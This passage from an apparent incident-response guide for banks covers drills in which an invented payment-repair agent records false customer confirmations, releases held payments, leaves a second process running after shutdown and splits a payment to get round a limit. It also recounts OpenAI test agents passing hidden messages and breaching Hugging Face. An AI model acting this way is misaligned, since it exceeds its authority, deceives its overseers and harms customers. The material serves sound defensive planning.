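That deadline depends on how many repairs the clerks can make in an hour, which the bank may never have measured. If they are out of practice and manage only 120, the backlog reaches 2,400 after five hours. If half of them have to leave the queue to recover money the agent wrongly sent, the repair rate falls to 100 an hour and the bank has 4.8 hours. A stop that includes fraud screening makes this worse, because the people who can check fraud alerts by hand may be the same clerks. Plans that look adequate for each service separately can fail when both services need the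 same twenty people.

After a restart under a cap of 900 repairs an hour, clearing 2,400 payments takes another eight working hours.

### Testing the fallback

The simplest test is to switch the agent off for an hour on an ordinary day and count how many payments the clerks repair. The bank can choose a quiet hour and keep an engineer ready to restart the agent. If the clerks repair 120 payments and the plan assumed 200, the planners should correct the figure in every document that uses it. The first hour is a poor guide to the sixth, when people are tired and the easy repairs are gone, so an occasional longer test is worthwhile.

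The first attempt to run a service without the agent will probably uncover ordinary problems that would not come up in a meeting about the fallback plan. A clerk's access to the payment system may have lapsed, or the screen she used to work from may no longer exist. She may also rely on a list of common errors that the agent keeps up to date.

The clerks' accuracy matters too. If 5 per cent of their repairs send money to the wrong account, a team making 200 repairs an hour misdirects ten payments an hour. Evaluators can add dummy payments with known correct repairs to the queue and check how the clerks handle them.

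The fallback drill should continue until somebody has to decide whether to restart the agent. By the fifth hour, the head of payments will want it back, and the engineer may have found the second process but not the reason for the false confirmations. OpenAI's experience in July is a warning against restarting as soon as the known flaws are fixed. The invented bank could require written answers to three questions before any restart: what caused the behaviour, who searched for anything the agent left behind, and what limits will apply for the first day. Participants under pressure may agree to waive one of these, and observers should record which one and who agreed.

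### How ready banks are

The most widely quoted figure comes from Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026). In April 2026 the company, which sells compliance software and services, asked 230 US banking professionals in which area of AI incident response their institution was least prepared. Regulatory reporting of AI failures was the answer for 38 per cent, kill-switch protocols for 34 per cent, and either attacks on AI systems or compensating customers for the remaining 28 per cent.

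The survey doesn't support American Banker's headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026). Each respondent had to pick one of four areas, and a bank with excellent plans in all four still has a weakest one. The respondents were also individuals, so 72 per cent of them needn't represent 72 per cent of banks. Wolters Kluwer's own press release (2026) added to the confusion by describing the 34 per cent as respondents who said that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place". Corporate Compliance Insights reported the result correctly, as the two areas in which respondents felt least prepared.

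If everyone had answered at random, about half would have named one of the top two answers, so bankers still seem to worry more about stopping and reporting a failure than about the alternatives. The finding doesn't show how many banks have a kill switch.

IT-Online reports that 42 per cent of respondents to the FT Longitude survey lacked defined kill switches for AI models that cross preset limits. The figure deserves some caution because two of the survey's three backers sell AI software and benefit from the impression that banks need more of it. It also doesn't show whether the other 58 per cent have ever used their kill switches. Grant Thornton (2026), a consultancy, surveyed 950 business executives and found that banks were more likely than firms in any other industry to call their AI controls untested.

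Reuters reported in November 2026 that several large and mid-sized US banks were limiting how long their agents can work, which systems they can reach and what credentials they hold. Four sources said banks were reviewing kill switches that would disconnect a faulty agent and identify any processes it had created. Three said banks had tested, reinforced or extended the controls that keep passwords and activity records out of agents' reach. Only one mentioned tests of backup processes, which covered loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews.

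These are the right things to work on, and the interest in what an agent has created suggests that some banks no longer think a simple off button is enough. But the sources were anonymous, and Reuters gave no figures for how quickly any bank can stop an agent or how much work its staff can do by hand. A review of a kill switch could be a timed test or just a meeting about its design. Dehghantanha suggests regular "fire-drills" in which engineers trigger a harmless fault, such as an agent stuck in a loop, and time the automatic stop. Even a few results from these drills would tell us more about how well banks can stop an agent than any of the surveys do.

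### Stopping early or waiting for proof

A firm can have good reasons to wait before stopping an agent. Most odd payments have ordinary causes, and a team that stops the agent whenever a customer complains will spend much of the year repairing payments by hand. Staff may also come to distrust alarms after several false ones. A wide stop can also do harm if other banks see the firm's messages suddenly stop, assume an attack and cut their connections.

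Acting early is easiest to justify when the action is narrow and easy to undo. At the drill's rate of release, ten more minutes of investigation put another £2 million at risk, while a ten-minute pause would have added about 67 payments to the repair queue. Isolating the whole platform is far more disruptive. The bank can calculate in advance how likely a fault must be to justify each kind of stop. Even without that calculation, staff can usually pause the agent while they look for proof and hold off on wider measures until they have some.

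OpenAI's response on 27 June supports the case for early action. Axios quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The example is slightly awkward, though, because the responders already had proof of the cause. They had traced the activity to a hacking test and knew that its agents were using the server to pass messages and reach other parts of the network. They still advised that the test needn't stop, perhaps because odd behaviour seemed normal in a test of hacking. A bank that tells its staff to wait for proof should therefore say what they need proof of, since knowing that an agent caused the activity doesn't settle whether to stop the agent.

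A drill can compare rules for pausing an agent by giving two teams the same evidence but different standing instructions. One team must pause the agent after two unexplained complaints, and the other must first identify the cause. The bank should then run both versions again with a bad data file as the cause, because a rule that seems wise when the agent is at fault may seem hasty when it isn't.

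### Who may stop the agent

The argument for giving technical staff standing authority is mainly that they can act sooner. They are on shift, see the logs first and know how to stop the agent. If the on-call engineer has to wake an executive for permission, the agent keeps running in the meantime. Corporate Compliance Insights argues that authority spread across a committee tends to stall, and that one named person must hold it before an incident begins. In May 2026 the NCSC similarly advised organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

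Executives can fairly object to letting any engineer stop an agent. An engineer can see what the agent is doing but may not know that 300 care workers are due their wages at noon, or that another bank is waiting for a large transfer. Executives will also have to answer to the supervisor for the disruption. And if any engineer can stop the agent at any time, an intruder with an engineer's login could stop it on the busiest day of the month.

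These objections apply mainly to the wider stops, so it makes sense to require more authority for actions that affect more services, as the invented bank's table does. The on-call engineer may pause one agent without asking anyone, and the bank should promise in writing not to punish her for a pause made in good faith, even if it turns out to be a mistake. To stop the platform or the model, she needs approval from someone who can see the other services. If that person doesn't answer within ten minutes, the decision passes to the duty manager.

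Written authority to stop an agent isn't enough if people hesitate to use it. Exercise control can make the head of payments unreachable at 09:35 and see whether the duty manager acts at 09:45 or keeps trying to call. It can also have an executive ring the engineer two minutes after she pauses the agent and demand to know why payments have stopped. If she restarts the agent to end the conversation, she didn't have the authority in practice.

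Moving authority down to technical staff won't fix a lack of information. At OpenAI, on-call staff advised against stopping the test. According to the company's technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the significance of the message board when they repaired the server a week later. Neither group would necessarily have stopped the agents sooner if it had had more power. So whoever holds the authority at the invented bank also receives the clerks' complaints and the engineer's logs in the same place, and the drill should check that both arrive.

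## Testing reports to supervisors and coordination with other firms

By 10:15 on the morning of the drill, the invented bank has stopped the repair agent and the process it left behind, but it has not told the supervisor. If the clerk's discovery at 09:22 counts as detecting an incident, the bank has used 53 minutes of the four hours it has to report.

### Deadlines and what starts them

From 18 March 2027, British firms will use a single form to report serious operational incidents to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. According to the FCA's *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026), most firms should report as soon as practicable, and within 24 hours of determining that an incident is serious enough to report. Payment service providers, which include banks that offer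 payment accounts, have four hours from first detecting the incident. They already work to that limit, so the invented bank can rehearse it now.

| Rule | Time allowed for the first report | What starts the clock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK, payment service providers | 4 hours | First detecting the incident |
| UK, other firms, from March 2027 | 24 hours | Determining that the incident meets a reporting threshold |
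| EU, Digital Operational Resilience Act | 4 hours, within an outer limit of 24 hours | Classifying the incident as major (4 hours) and becoming aware of it (24 hours) |
| US banking agencies (2021) | 36 hours | Determining that a serious computer-security incident has occurred |
| New York cybersecurity regulation (2023) | 72 hours | Determining that a cybersecurity incident has occurred |
| Singapore technology risk notice (2013) | 1 hour | Discovering a serious malfunction or security incident |

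The EU limits come from the detailed rule reproduced in Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*. The last three rows give each rule as of the year shown, so a bank operating in those places should check for later amendments before building a drill around the rules.

Some of these deadlines run from when staff notice a problem, and others from when somebody makes a decision about it. A bank can delay the second kind by putting off the decision. If its committee doesn't meet until five o'clock, the 24 hours start at five o'clock. The EU's outer limit largely prevents this. A deadline that runs from detection, however, can pass before the bank knows whether it has anything to report.

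The EU also requires later reports as the firm learns more. According to a Council of the EU document, the authorities drafting the rule chose to count each deadline from the submission of the previous report. A bank that files early therefore brings its next deadline forward, and observers can note whether anyone suggests holding back a finished report to avoid this.

One incident can create several reporting duties at once. *Looking Ahead* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, lists British and EU data protection law, the EU resilience act and EU market abuse rules as regimes that may apply alongside the new British one. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes a proposal to create a single entry point for cyber incident reports in the EU. This would save staff from entering the same facts several times, but they would still have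 to decide when the bank became aware of the incident.

### Whether an agent's misconduct is an incident

Under the new British definition, an operational incident disrupts a firm's operations and either interrupts a service to someone outside the firm or affects the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of that person's data. The invented bank's payment service was running normally, with no intrusion, so the first part hardly applies before the bank stops the agent. The second part fits better because the agent recorded confirmations that no customer had given.

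The FCA's guidance includes a similar case without an attacker. An analyst uploads the wrong payment configuration file, the firm's checks miss the error, and the firm sends money to the wrong people.

The incident must also pose a serious risk to consumers, to the soundness of firms, or to markets. During the FCA's consultation, about 43 per cent of the 65 respondents who answered disagreed with the draft thresholds, and some respondents wanted numerical ones. The FCA replied in *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026) that these would be impractical for firms of such different sizes, but its guidance does give examples with figures. In one, a software change stops customers from paying in shops, and the payment firm reports because the fault affects more than £5 million of transactions. The invented bank's agent passed £5 million at 09:25. Although a payment sent wrongly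 differs from one that fails, the comparison makes it hard to call the incident minor.

The agent that split a £38,000 payment into four is a harder case. The money reached the right account and no customer lost anything, so the bank probably doesn't have to file an incident report. If a firm contains an event before it meets a reporting threshold, the FCA treats it as a near miss. But a firm must still tell the regulator anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told, and a supervisor would probably expect to hear that an agent had found a way round a payment limit. The bank would tell its usual supervisory contact instead of using the incident form. The case makes a good short exercise for a compliance team because, without an outage, the team has to judge whether the regulator should be told.

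EU law is less clear. The EU act covers incidents that compromise the security of a firm's network and information systems, and lawyers could disagree about whether that includes an agent using a valid login for something the login allowed. The bank can ask its supervisor for a view before the drill, or let the participants debate the question and record how long they take.

The case for reporting under British rules becomes clearer once the bank stops the agent, because rejected payments start to queue and customers lose part of a service. The FCA excludes controlled interruptions such as planned updates, but an emergency stop is hardly routine. The FCA also expects a firm to report before it exceeds its impact tolerance, and the fictional bank would exceed its tolerance at 15:47.

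### The incident hour by hour

Suppose the invented bank has an EU subsidiary that uses the same agent and has the same incident at the same local times. At 11:30 on Monday, each bank's incident committee decides that the incident is serious enough to report. The table compares the British limit for payment service providers with the EU's two limits.

| Event that might start a clock | Time | UK report due | EU report due |
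| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A clerk finds confirmations with no record of a call | 09:22 | Monday 13:22 | Tuesday 09:22 |
| The duty manager blames the agent and decides to stop it | 09:41 | Monday 13:41 | Tuesday 09:41 |
| The committee classifies the incident | 11:30 | No separate limit | Monday 15:30 |

If the clerk's discovery started the clock, the British bank has less than two hours left at 11:30 to file its British report, which is due at 13:22. An engineer's two-hour log search ends at 12:20, leaving an hour to add the findings to that report. The EU report is due at 15:30, 17 minutes before the backlog reaches the bank's tolerance.

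If *A* is the time of awareness and *C* is the time of classification, the EU report is due at

min(*A* + 24 hours, *C* + 4 hours)

so the meaning of awareness affects the deadline only if the bank takes more than 20 hours to classify the incident. In Britain, the payment provider's deadline is four hours after detection, whenever the committee meets. If it met at 14:00, the bank would have missed the deadline before deciding that it had one. The FCA says it won't penalise a firm for reporting after an incident escalates, but that is little comfort to a bank whose incident was already serious at 09:25 and which simply hadn't assessed it.

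Counting from diagnosis instead of discovery makes a difference of only 19 minutes here. If staff had blamed a bad data file until 15:00, counting from diagnosis would have moved the British deadline from 13:22 to 19:00. Counting from discovery is safer, since the rule refers to detecting the incident and doesn't mention its cause. A strict supervisor might even count from 09:14, when the letting agent complained. The form has a compulsory field for the time of detection, so whoever fills it in has to choose one of these times.

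These deadlines also affect the drill's timetable. If exercise control jumps from 10:30 to 14:00, it skips both the committee meeting and the British deadline. It should jump only to 11:00 and then run the reporting work in real time.

### Filing before the cause is known

In its first British incident report, a bank must describe the incident, rate its severity, and list the actions it has taken or plans to take. It can leave out the cause and give the origin as "unknown". This suits incidents involving an agent that the bank built on an outside provider's model, because nobody may know for days whether the bank's instructions or the provider's update caused the fault.

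The PRA's *Operational resilience* (2026) makes the executive in charge of operations responsible for the reporting process, but the PRA doesn't expect that person to sign off each report. To test whether the firm can report on time without that sign-off, exercise control can make the chief operating officer unreachable from 12:30.

The PRA also thinks that if a firm activates its crisis arrangements, the incident is likely to meet the reporting threshold. A bank that convenes its crisis team at 10:00 would therefore struggle to argue that it didn't determine until the next day that the threshold was met. The PRA accepts that judgements depend on what a firm knows at the time, and that a firm may need more than 24 hours if the incident takes up all its resources.

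Firms can withdraw a report that proves unnecessary, which is a good reason to file early. But some firms told the FCA that vague thresholds would lead them to report minor incidents, and a regulator reading hundreds of those may be slower to spot a serious one. In urgent cases, the FCA suggests phoning or emailing the usual supervisory contact first, though the reporting deadline still applies.

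For the drill itself, the FCA publishes the form as a spreadsheet, so staff can complete it without going near the live reporting system.

### When several firms use one model

Suppose four other banks run repair agents on the same model, and the provider's overnight update caused the false confirmations at all five. The invented bank notices at 09:22, but one of the others, which has had fewer complaints, wouldn't notice until 10:30. The quickest warning probably goes through the provider, because it knows which firms use the model and the banks don't. If the invented bank rings the provider at 09:50, and the provider's warning lets the other bank stop its agent at 10:00, that is half an hour before the other bank would have noticed the problem itself. At the invented bank's rate of release, it avoids wrongly sending £6 million.

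A warning can also be wrong. If the invented bank's own instructions caused the fault and the other four banks unnecessarily stop their agents for an hour, they add 1,600 payments to their repair queues (assuming the banks are the same size). A warning therefore works better if it includes something to check, such as "Look for confirmations with no record of a call", and not just "stop your agents". Each bank can then find out within minutes whether it has the same fault.

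Going through the supervisors is slower but reaches more firms. The British form requires a supplier's name only when the firm selects "third party" as the origin. If all five banks honestly select "unknown", the five reports that reach the regulators by 13:22 may not mention the provider the banks share, which would make the pattern harder to see. Drill participants should therefore put the model and its version in the free-text description. From March 2027, firms must also register their material supplier arrangements with the regulators, who could then look up the provider's other users, provided those firms judged the arrangement material.

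The PRA expects a firm to take reasonable steps to learn the root cause of an incident from its supplier. The supplier may refuse to discuss its other customers, so the person playing it in the drill could confirm that similar reports exist without naming anyone. Much of what other firms need isn't confidential, including the model version, when the behaviour began, how to recognise it and which remedy failed. Customer names, credentials and trading positions should stay inside the bank unless its lawyers have approved a way to share them.

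Participants also need to agree on who may receive a message. Security teams show this with labels from the Traffic Light Protocol. CMORG, the partnership that runs SIMEX, marked its June guidance on frontier AI "TLP CLEAR", which means anyone may pass it on. A bank could practise putting a more restrictive label on its first warning.

### One firm's precaution, another firm's problem

A precautionary shutdown can do more harm outside the firm than inside it. If the invented bank halts all outgoing payments at 10:00, it prevents further losses. But another bank may need £300 million from it to make its own payments at noon, and would then have to borrow or pay late. The PRA gives a similar example, in which a software failure at a payment processor leaves several firms short of cash.

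The Bank of England's July report describes the same danger at a supplier, where a defensive shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many institutions at once. A provider that withdraws a model from all its customers could have the same effect. UK Finance (2026), the banking trade body, notes that the Bank expects important technology suppliers to be resilient even if the authorities haven't designated them as critical third parties.

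Exercise control can test this by having the other bank's treasurer call at 10:20 to ask which payments have stopped, whether the bank can exempt the £300 million, and when it will next review the halt. He doesn't need to know why the payments stopped. If nobody can answer his questions, the bank doesn't fully understand what it has stopped.

### Where British firms can coordinate

CMORG mainly helps firms prepare. In May 2026 it brought firms, authorities and the National Cyber Security Centre together to discuss frontier AI, and later ran a webinar on reducing the risks. During a sector-wide incident, firms and authorities would follow the Sector Response Framework, which they practised in SIMEX. Five misbehaving repair agents might not look like a sector-wide incident at 10:00, so a joint drill should test who decides whether to treat them as one.

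The Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum is newer and narrower in purpose. According to the Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026), the Bank launched it in July 2026 for systemically important banks and market infrastructures in groups with UK headquarters. The FCA, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre also take part. Members share their experience of using frontier AI for cyber defence, and the forum publishes common themes for security and AI specialists without adding regulatory expectations.

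It could help the invented bank if the bank were large enough to join, since its engineers would at least know whom to call at other members. But the group's stated purpose doesn't include handling live incidents or agents that exceed their authority, and smaller banks using the same model would not be members. They would have to rely on the provider, CMORG or the regulators. The FCA says it will be able to share relevant information from incident reports with industry through established channels where appropriate. A joint drill could measure how long that takes, which matters because the Bank of England has asked whether the sector needs more cooperation on sharing information and on recovery.

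### Messages while the cause is uncertain

The invented bank's first message of the day wrongly told the letting agent that her hold had expired. Without meaning to deceive her, the call handler had guessed at a cause because the customer wanted one.

By 10:00 the bank knows that it has released payments that customers had asked it to hold, but not why or how many. In a useful notice, the bank would say what happened, ask those customers to check their accounts and promise another update by noon. It should also ask them to call the number on their bank card, because thieves may send fake messages about the incident with links to fraudulent websites.

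The press office will want to name a cause. "Technical fault" sounds reassuring but could prove false within hours, and "cyberattack" may lead other banks to disconnect. In RAND's exercises, participants chose incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed, so a guess in a public notice can influence decisions outside the bank. "We have found no evidence of an attack" is also risky, because after ten minutes of looking it is true but tells readers almost nothing. Hugging Face handled this reasonably well in July, when it blamed an autonomous agent without guessing whose it was.

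A customer who learns at 10:00 that her £6,200 has gone has a better chance of getting it back than one who learns at 16:00. There is also a case for waiting until the facts are clear, because a public notice may alarm thousands of unaffected customers, and correcting it an hour later makes the bank look as though it has lost control. The bank can avoid much of this conflict by contacting affected customers directly, since the clerk's report already shows which payments have a confirmation but no record of a call.

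If the bank has listed shares, its lawyers must also consider whether the news could move the share price. A treasurer who privately tells one trading partner that payments will stop all afternoon may give that firm an advantage over other investors. A drill can have the trading partner and a journalist call different people at the bank at the same minute, then compare the answers they get.

### What assessors should record

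Assessors should record when each message left the bank, what claim it contained, whether the claim was true and, if not, when the bank corrected it. These entries come from an invented run of the drill.

| Message | Time | What was wrong | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call handler to the letting agent | 09:14 | Said that the hold had expired | 11:50, by telephone |
| Notice on the bank's website | 10:00 | Said that releases had stopped, while 8 a minute continued until 10:15 | None |
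| First report to the regulators | 13:05 | Gave 1,584 payments worth £7.9 million. The true figures were 2,104 and £10.5 million | 15:10 |

The report was on time, 3 hours 43 minutes after the clerk's discovery, but it left out a quarter of the payments. Whoever wrote it relied on the agent's own log, which doesn't cover the second process. Assessors should mark the omission as an avoidable error because the payment system's records already showed the missing payments. Entering "unknown" for the cause was accurate, and the bank shouldn't lose marks for it.

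The error in the website notice is easy to miss because the notice became true after 15 minutes without being corrected. It repeated the engineer's mistaken report that the agent was off, so the assessor should trace the claim back to him instead of blaming the press office. The assessor should also trace corrections, because if the bank gave the provider the figure of 1,584 and corrected it only with the regulators, the provider is still working from the wrong number.

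Assessors should also record whose time the reporting took. If a compliance officer keeps the engineer who is looking for the second process on the phone for twenty minutes, another 160 payments worth £800,000 go out.

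## Measuring containment time

A containment time means little unless the bank says when the clock starts and stops. In the invented bank's drill, the engineer reported that the agent was off 47 minutes after it began releasing payments without authority. Releases continued for another 28 minutes, so the bank could report a containment time of either 47 or 75 minutes. Counting from 09:22, when the clerk opened the release report, until the releases stopped would give 53 minutes.

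### Six time stamps

| Time stamp | What it marks | Drill | Where the time comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Onset | The agent first acts outside its authority | 09:00 | Ground truth in a drill, system logs in a real incident |
| First signal | Evidence first appears where staff could see it | 09:08 | Dashboard log |
| Recognition | Somebody realises that something is wrong and tells a colleague | 09:22 | Observer, checked against the telephone log |
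| Decision | Somebody with authority orders a stop | 09:41 | Observer |
| Action | The stop takes effect | 09:47 | Access log |
| Verified containment | Evidence shows that nothing the agent started is still active | 10:15 | Payment system log, checked against the ground truth |

Recording the first signal and recognition separately shows whether the bank lacked evidence or overlooked it. Here the payments team had a warning on its dashboard for 14 minutes before the clerk rang the duty manager. The table has no separate row for diagnosis because the duty manager concluded that the agent was the cause and decided to stop it in the same minute. Evaluators should record the diagnosis and the decision separately when they are far apart.

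System logs are the better source for anything a machine does. According to Hindustan Times, one banking source said institutions need to record which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved it. But no log shows when the duty manager decided to act, so observers need a rule for timing decisions. The invented bank counts a decision as made when a clear instruction reaches someone who can carry it out. The remark "We should probably stop it", made at 09:38 to nobody in particular, doesn't meet that rule. If two observers working separately record times three minutes apart for the same decision, the bank knows any interval that starts or ends with that decision only to within about three minutes.

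The clocks used to time the drill also have to be synchronized. If the access console's clock runs four minutes fast, a six-minute gap between decision and action will be recorded as ten minutes, and the bank may spend money on a faster kill switch that it doesn't need.

The 75-minute figure relies on ground truth that is available only in a drill. Exercise control could use it at 10:15 to confirm that the second process was the last thing running. The bank's staff had no such record, and the engineer didn't finish searching the logs until 12:20. In a real incident, the harm would still have stopped after 75 minutes, but the bank would have verified containment after 200 minutes at the earliest. Evaluators should record both times, because managers can't safely restart the agent until their own staff have evidence of containment.

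The clock should start at onset, even though nobody knows about the problem yet. If it started at recognition, the bank could improve its time by noticing the problem later. If the clerk had opened the release report at 09:35 and everything else had happened as before, the time from recognition to containment would have fallen from 53 minutes to 40, but the bank would have lost just as much money.

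The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), which sets rules for classifying incidents, also requires firms to measure an incident's duration from the moment it occurs. A firm uses the time of detection only if it can't establish that moment. If it learns that the incident began before anyone detected it, it measures from the time the incident was recorded in its logs or other data. The duration ends when the firm resolves the incident, so it will usually be longer than the containment time.

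In a real incident, it can be hard to decide which signal was the first. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July and took its initial containment measures on 20 July, an apparent response time of about a day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the 19 July signal as an alert about unusual identity-related requests between programs. The response time is nine days if measured from the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and 23 days if measured from the earlier alert on 27 June. Evaluators should therefore look for the earliest evidence instead of accepting the alert that finally got a response.

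### What each interval costs

The agent and its second process together released £0.2 million a minute until 09:47. After that, the second process alone released £0.04 million a minute.

| Interval | Minutes | Loss per minute | Gross loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Onset to first signal | 8 | £0.2m | £1.60m |
| First signal to recognition | 14 | £0.2m | £2.80m |
| Recognition to decision | 19 | £0.2m | £3.80m |
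| Decision to action | 6 | £0.2m | £1.20m |
| Action to verified containment | 28 | £0.04m | £1.12m |
| Total | 75 | | £10.52m |

The general formula adds up the minutes in each phase, multiplied by the rate of loss in that phase:

*L* = *h*₁*t*₁ + *h*₂*t*₂ = (£0.2m × 47) + (£0.04m × 28) = £10.52m

The longest interval in the table, the 28 minutes spent finding the second process, cost the least. The 19 minutes of argument before the decision cost more than three times as much. A manager who looked only at the minutes would therefore start with the least costly interval.

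If the bank had both revoked the login and stopped the second process ten minutes sooner, it would have saved £2 million. Revoking only the login ten minutes sooner would have saved £1.6 million, because the second process would still have run until 10:15. Stopping only the second process ten minutes sooner would have saved £0.4 million.

These gross figures count every payment the bank wrongly released, including any it later recovers. If the bank recovers £8 million over the following week, its net loss is £2.52 million. But the amount recovered depends partly on whether recipients had already spent the money, so the net loss is a poor measure of how well staff responded that morning. The European Commission's rules also leave out recoveries when a firm calculates the economic impact of an incident, but they include costs that the calculation above omits, such as staff overtime, compensation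 and legal advice.

### Knight Capital

These amounts can become large. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to the market. The software was following old code, not making its own choices as an AI agent would, but staff faced the same problem of finding and stopping a fast system that had valid access.

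The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The old code on that server could no longer detect when a customer's order had been filled, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies.

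Knight's loss averaged a little over $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. This is only an average, since the final loss also depended on later changes in the price of the shares Knight was left holding. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, according to an SEC press release (2013), equal to about 70 seconds of losses at the average rate.

Knight's first signal came at 8:01 that morning, when an internal system sent staff the first of 97 emails that named the order software and described an error. The market didn't open until 9:30, so Knight had 89 minutes to find the fault before the losses started. But Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

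When trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building in one account. They couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account held positions from several sources. Their monitoring tool also fell behind when volumes were high. In the table's terms, recognition may have come within minutes, but it didn't lead to an effective stop.

Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse. An evaluator who recorded only the time of the first action would have credited Knight with a response at the moment it increased the damage. The rate of harm just before and after each action is therefore worth recording. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

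After a weekend disaster recovery test in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data on Monday morning, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. A bank that plants dummy payments for a drill should have someone check that none remain before it declares the drill over.

### Speed, harm and impact tolerance

At Knight's average rate, a ten-minute delay cost about $100 million. At the invented bank it cost £2 million, and an agent that misfiles internal documents might do no lasting damage in ten minutes. A single target such as "contain any agent within an hour" would be far too slow for a trading system and needlessly strict for a filing system. It makes more sense to start with the loss the bank can bear and work out the time from that:

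*T* = *M* / *h*

where *M* is the largest loss the bank will accept and *h* is the loss per minute. If the invented bank will accept £5 million, it has 25 minutes.

Some systems can exceed a limit before people can act. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up. It ended the 45 minutes with about $6.65 billion in long and short positions combined. If these grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in about a second. No drill will train a team to respond that fast, so it is more useful to test whether an automatic limit works. The SEC found that Knight hadn't connected its limit to anything that could stop orders.

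Ranking teams by containment time alone can put them in the wrong order, because the rate of harm also matters. Suppose another team at the invented bank revokes the login after 30 minutes but doesn't find the second process until minute 110. It loses £6 million before the revocation and £3.2 million afterwards. The total of £9.2 million is £1.3 million less than the first team lost, even though verified containment took 35 minutes longer.

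The money lost shouldn't entirely replace containment time as a measure, though. Staff who have just revoked the login don't know that the remaining process is releasing only a fifth as much money. As far as they know, it could be copying customer files or creating more processes. The loss formula uses rates that people know only afterwards, so the £3.2 million doesn't fully reflect the risk a team takes by leaving something running for 80 minutes.

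The bank's impact tolerance, under which no customer's payment should wait more than four hours, has to be checked separately from containment time. A team that contained the agent in 75 minutes may still have missed it, because payments start to queue only after the shutdown. With clerks repairing the oldest payments first, the longest wait would have reached four hours at 15:47, six hours after the shutdown.

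The PRA requires every impact tolerance to include a length of time and asks firms to consider adding other measures, such as the volume or value of interrupted transactions. These measures cover a service that has slowed or stopped, so a £5 million limit on wrongly released payments would be the invented bank's own addition. The PRA also accepts that continuing a service can sometimes do more harm than suspending it, for example when the firm can't trust the underlying data, and says that tolerances shouldn't force firms into inappropriate actions. The guidance therefore gives some support to a duty manager who halts payments to stop a rogue agent, even if customers wait too long as a result.

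The drill's results should compare the response with both limits. The invented bank passed its £5 million limit at 09:25, 22 minutes before anyone stopped the agent. It had six hours from the shutdown at 09:47 before any customer's wait exceeded the four-hour tolerance.

### Teams that never contain the agent

Suppose the invented bank runs the same drill with eight teams, and exercise control ends each run after 120 minutes. Six teams contain the agent, after 38, 52, 61, 75, 90 and 110 minutes. The other two have not contained it when their runs end.

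The failures have no containment time, but leaving them out makes the mean misleading. The mean of the other six is 71 minutes, which describes only the teams that succeeded. If the team that took 110 minutes had also failed, the mean of the remaining five would have fallen to about 63 minutes, so the bank would have appeared to get faster because another team failed.

Researchers who time hospital staff in simulations face the same difficulty. In *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, 30 nurses carried out tasks on patient monitors. The researchers timed only successful attempts because some nurses who failed had given up quickly while others kept trying. For one task, disconnecting a device and putting the bedside monitor on standby, the mean was eight seconds, but only 12 of the 30 nurses succeeded. The researchers reported the success rate beside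 the mean, and a bank that reports the 71 minutes should at least do the same.

Counting each failure as 120 minutes raises the mean to 83.25 minutes. This is better but still too low by an unknown amount, because both teams would have needed more than 120 minutes. R Documentation's *Print a Short Summary of a Survival Curve*, part of the manual for the statistics program R, calls the result of this calculation a restricted mean. Here it is the average time the agent remained uncontained during the first 120 minutes. With that label the figure is accurate, and the bank can compare it with later drills that use the same cut-off.

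The Kaplan–Meier estimate avoids having to invent a time for the failures. Medical researchers developed the method's main uses in studies of survival, where some patients are still alive when the study ends. In a drill, the event is containment instead of death, so a curve that falls quickly is good news. The estimated share of teams that have not contained the agent by time *t* is

*S*(*t*) = the product of (1 − *d*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ) over every containment time up to *t*

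where *d*ᵢ is the number of teams that contain the agent at that time and *n*ᵢ is the number still trying just before it.

| Minutes | Teams still trying | Teams that contain it | Share still uncontained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 38 | 8 | 1 | 87.5% |
| 52 | 7 | 1 | 75% |
| 61 | 6 | 1 | 62.5% |
| 75 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
| 90 | 4 | 1 | 37.5% |
| 110 | 3 | 1 | 25% |

The median is 75 minutes, the time by which half the teams have contained the agent. The two failures affect the median by keeping the curve high, but their unknown containment times don't change it. Software may give a different answer because the curve stays at exactly 50 per cent from 75 to 90 minutes. R reports the midpoint, 82.5 minutes. Either convention is acceptable if the bank states which one it uses and keeps to it across drills.

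With a fixed cut-off and no interruptions, the method gives the same shares as simple counting. It is more useful when a run ends early. Suppose a real outage had forced exercise control to end one of the failed runs after 70 minutes. That team counts among those still trying at 38, 52 and 61 minutes, then drops out of the calculation. Of the four teams still trying just before 75 minutes, one succeeds, so the share of runs still uncontained falls from 62.5 to about 47 per cent. The bank uses the 70 minutes it observed without guessing what would have happened next.

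This works only if the reason for ending the run was unrelated to how the team was doing. If a facilitator ends a struggling team's run early, the remaining teams are better than average, and the curve will fall too fast.

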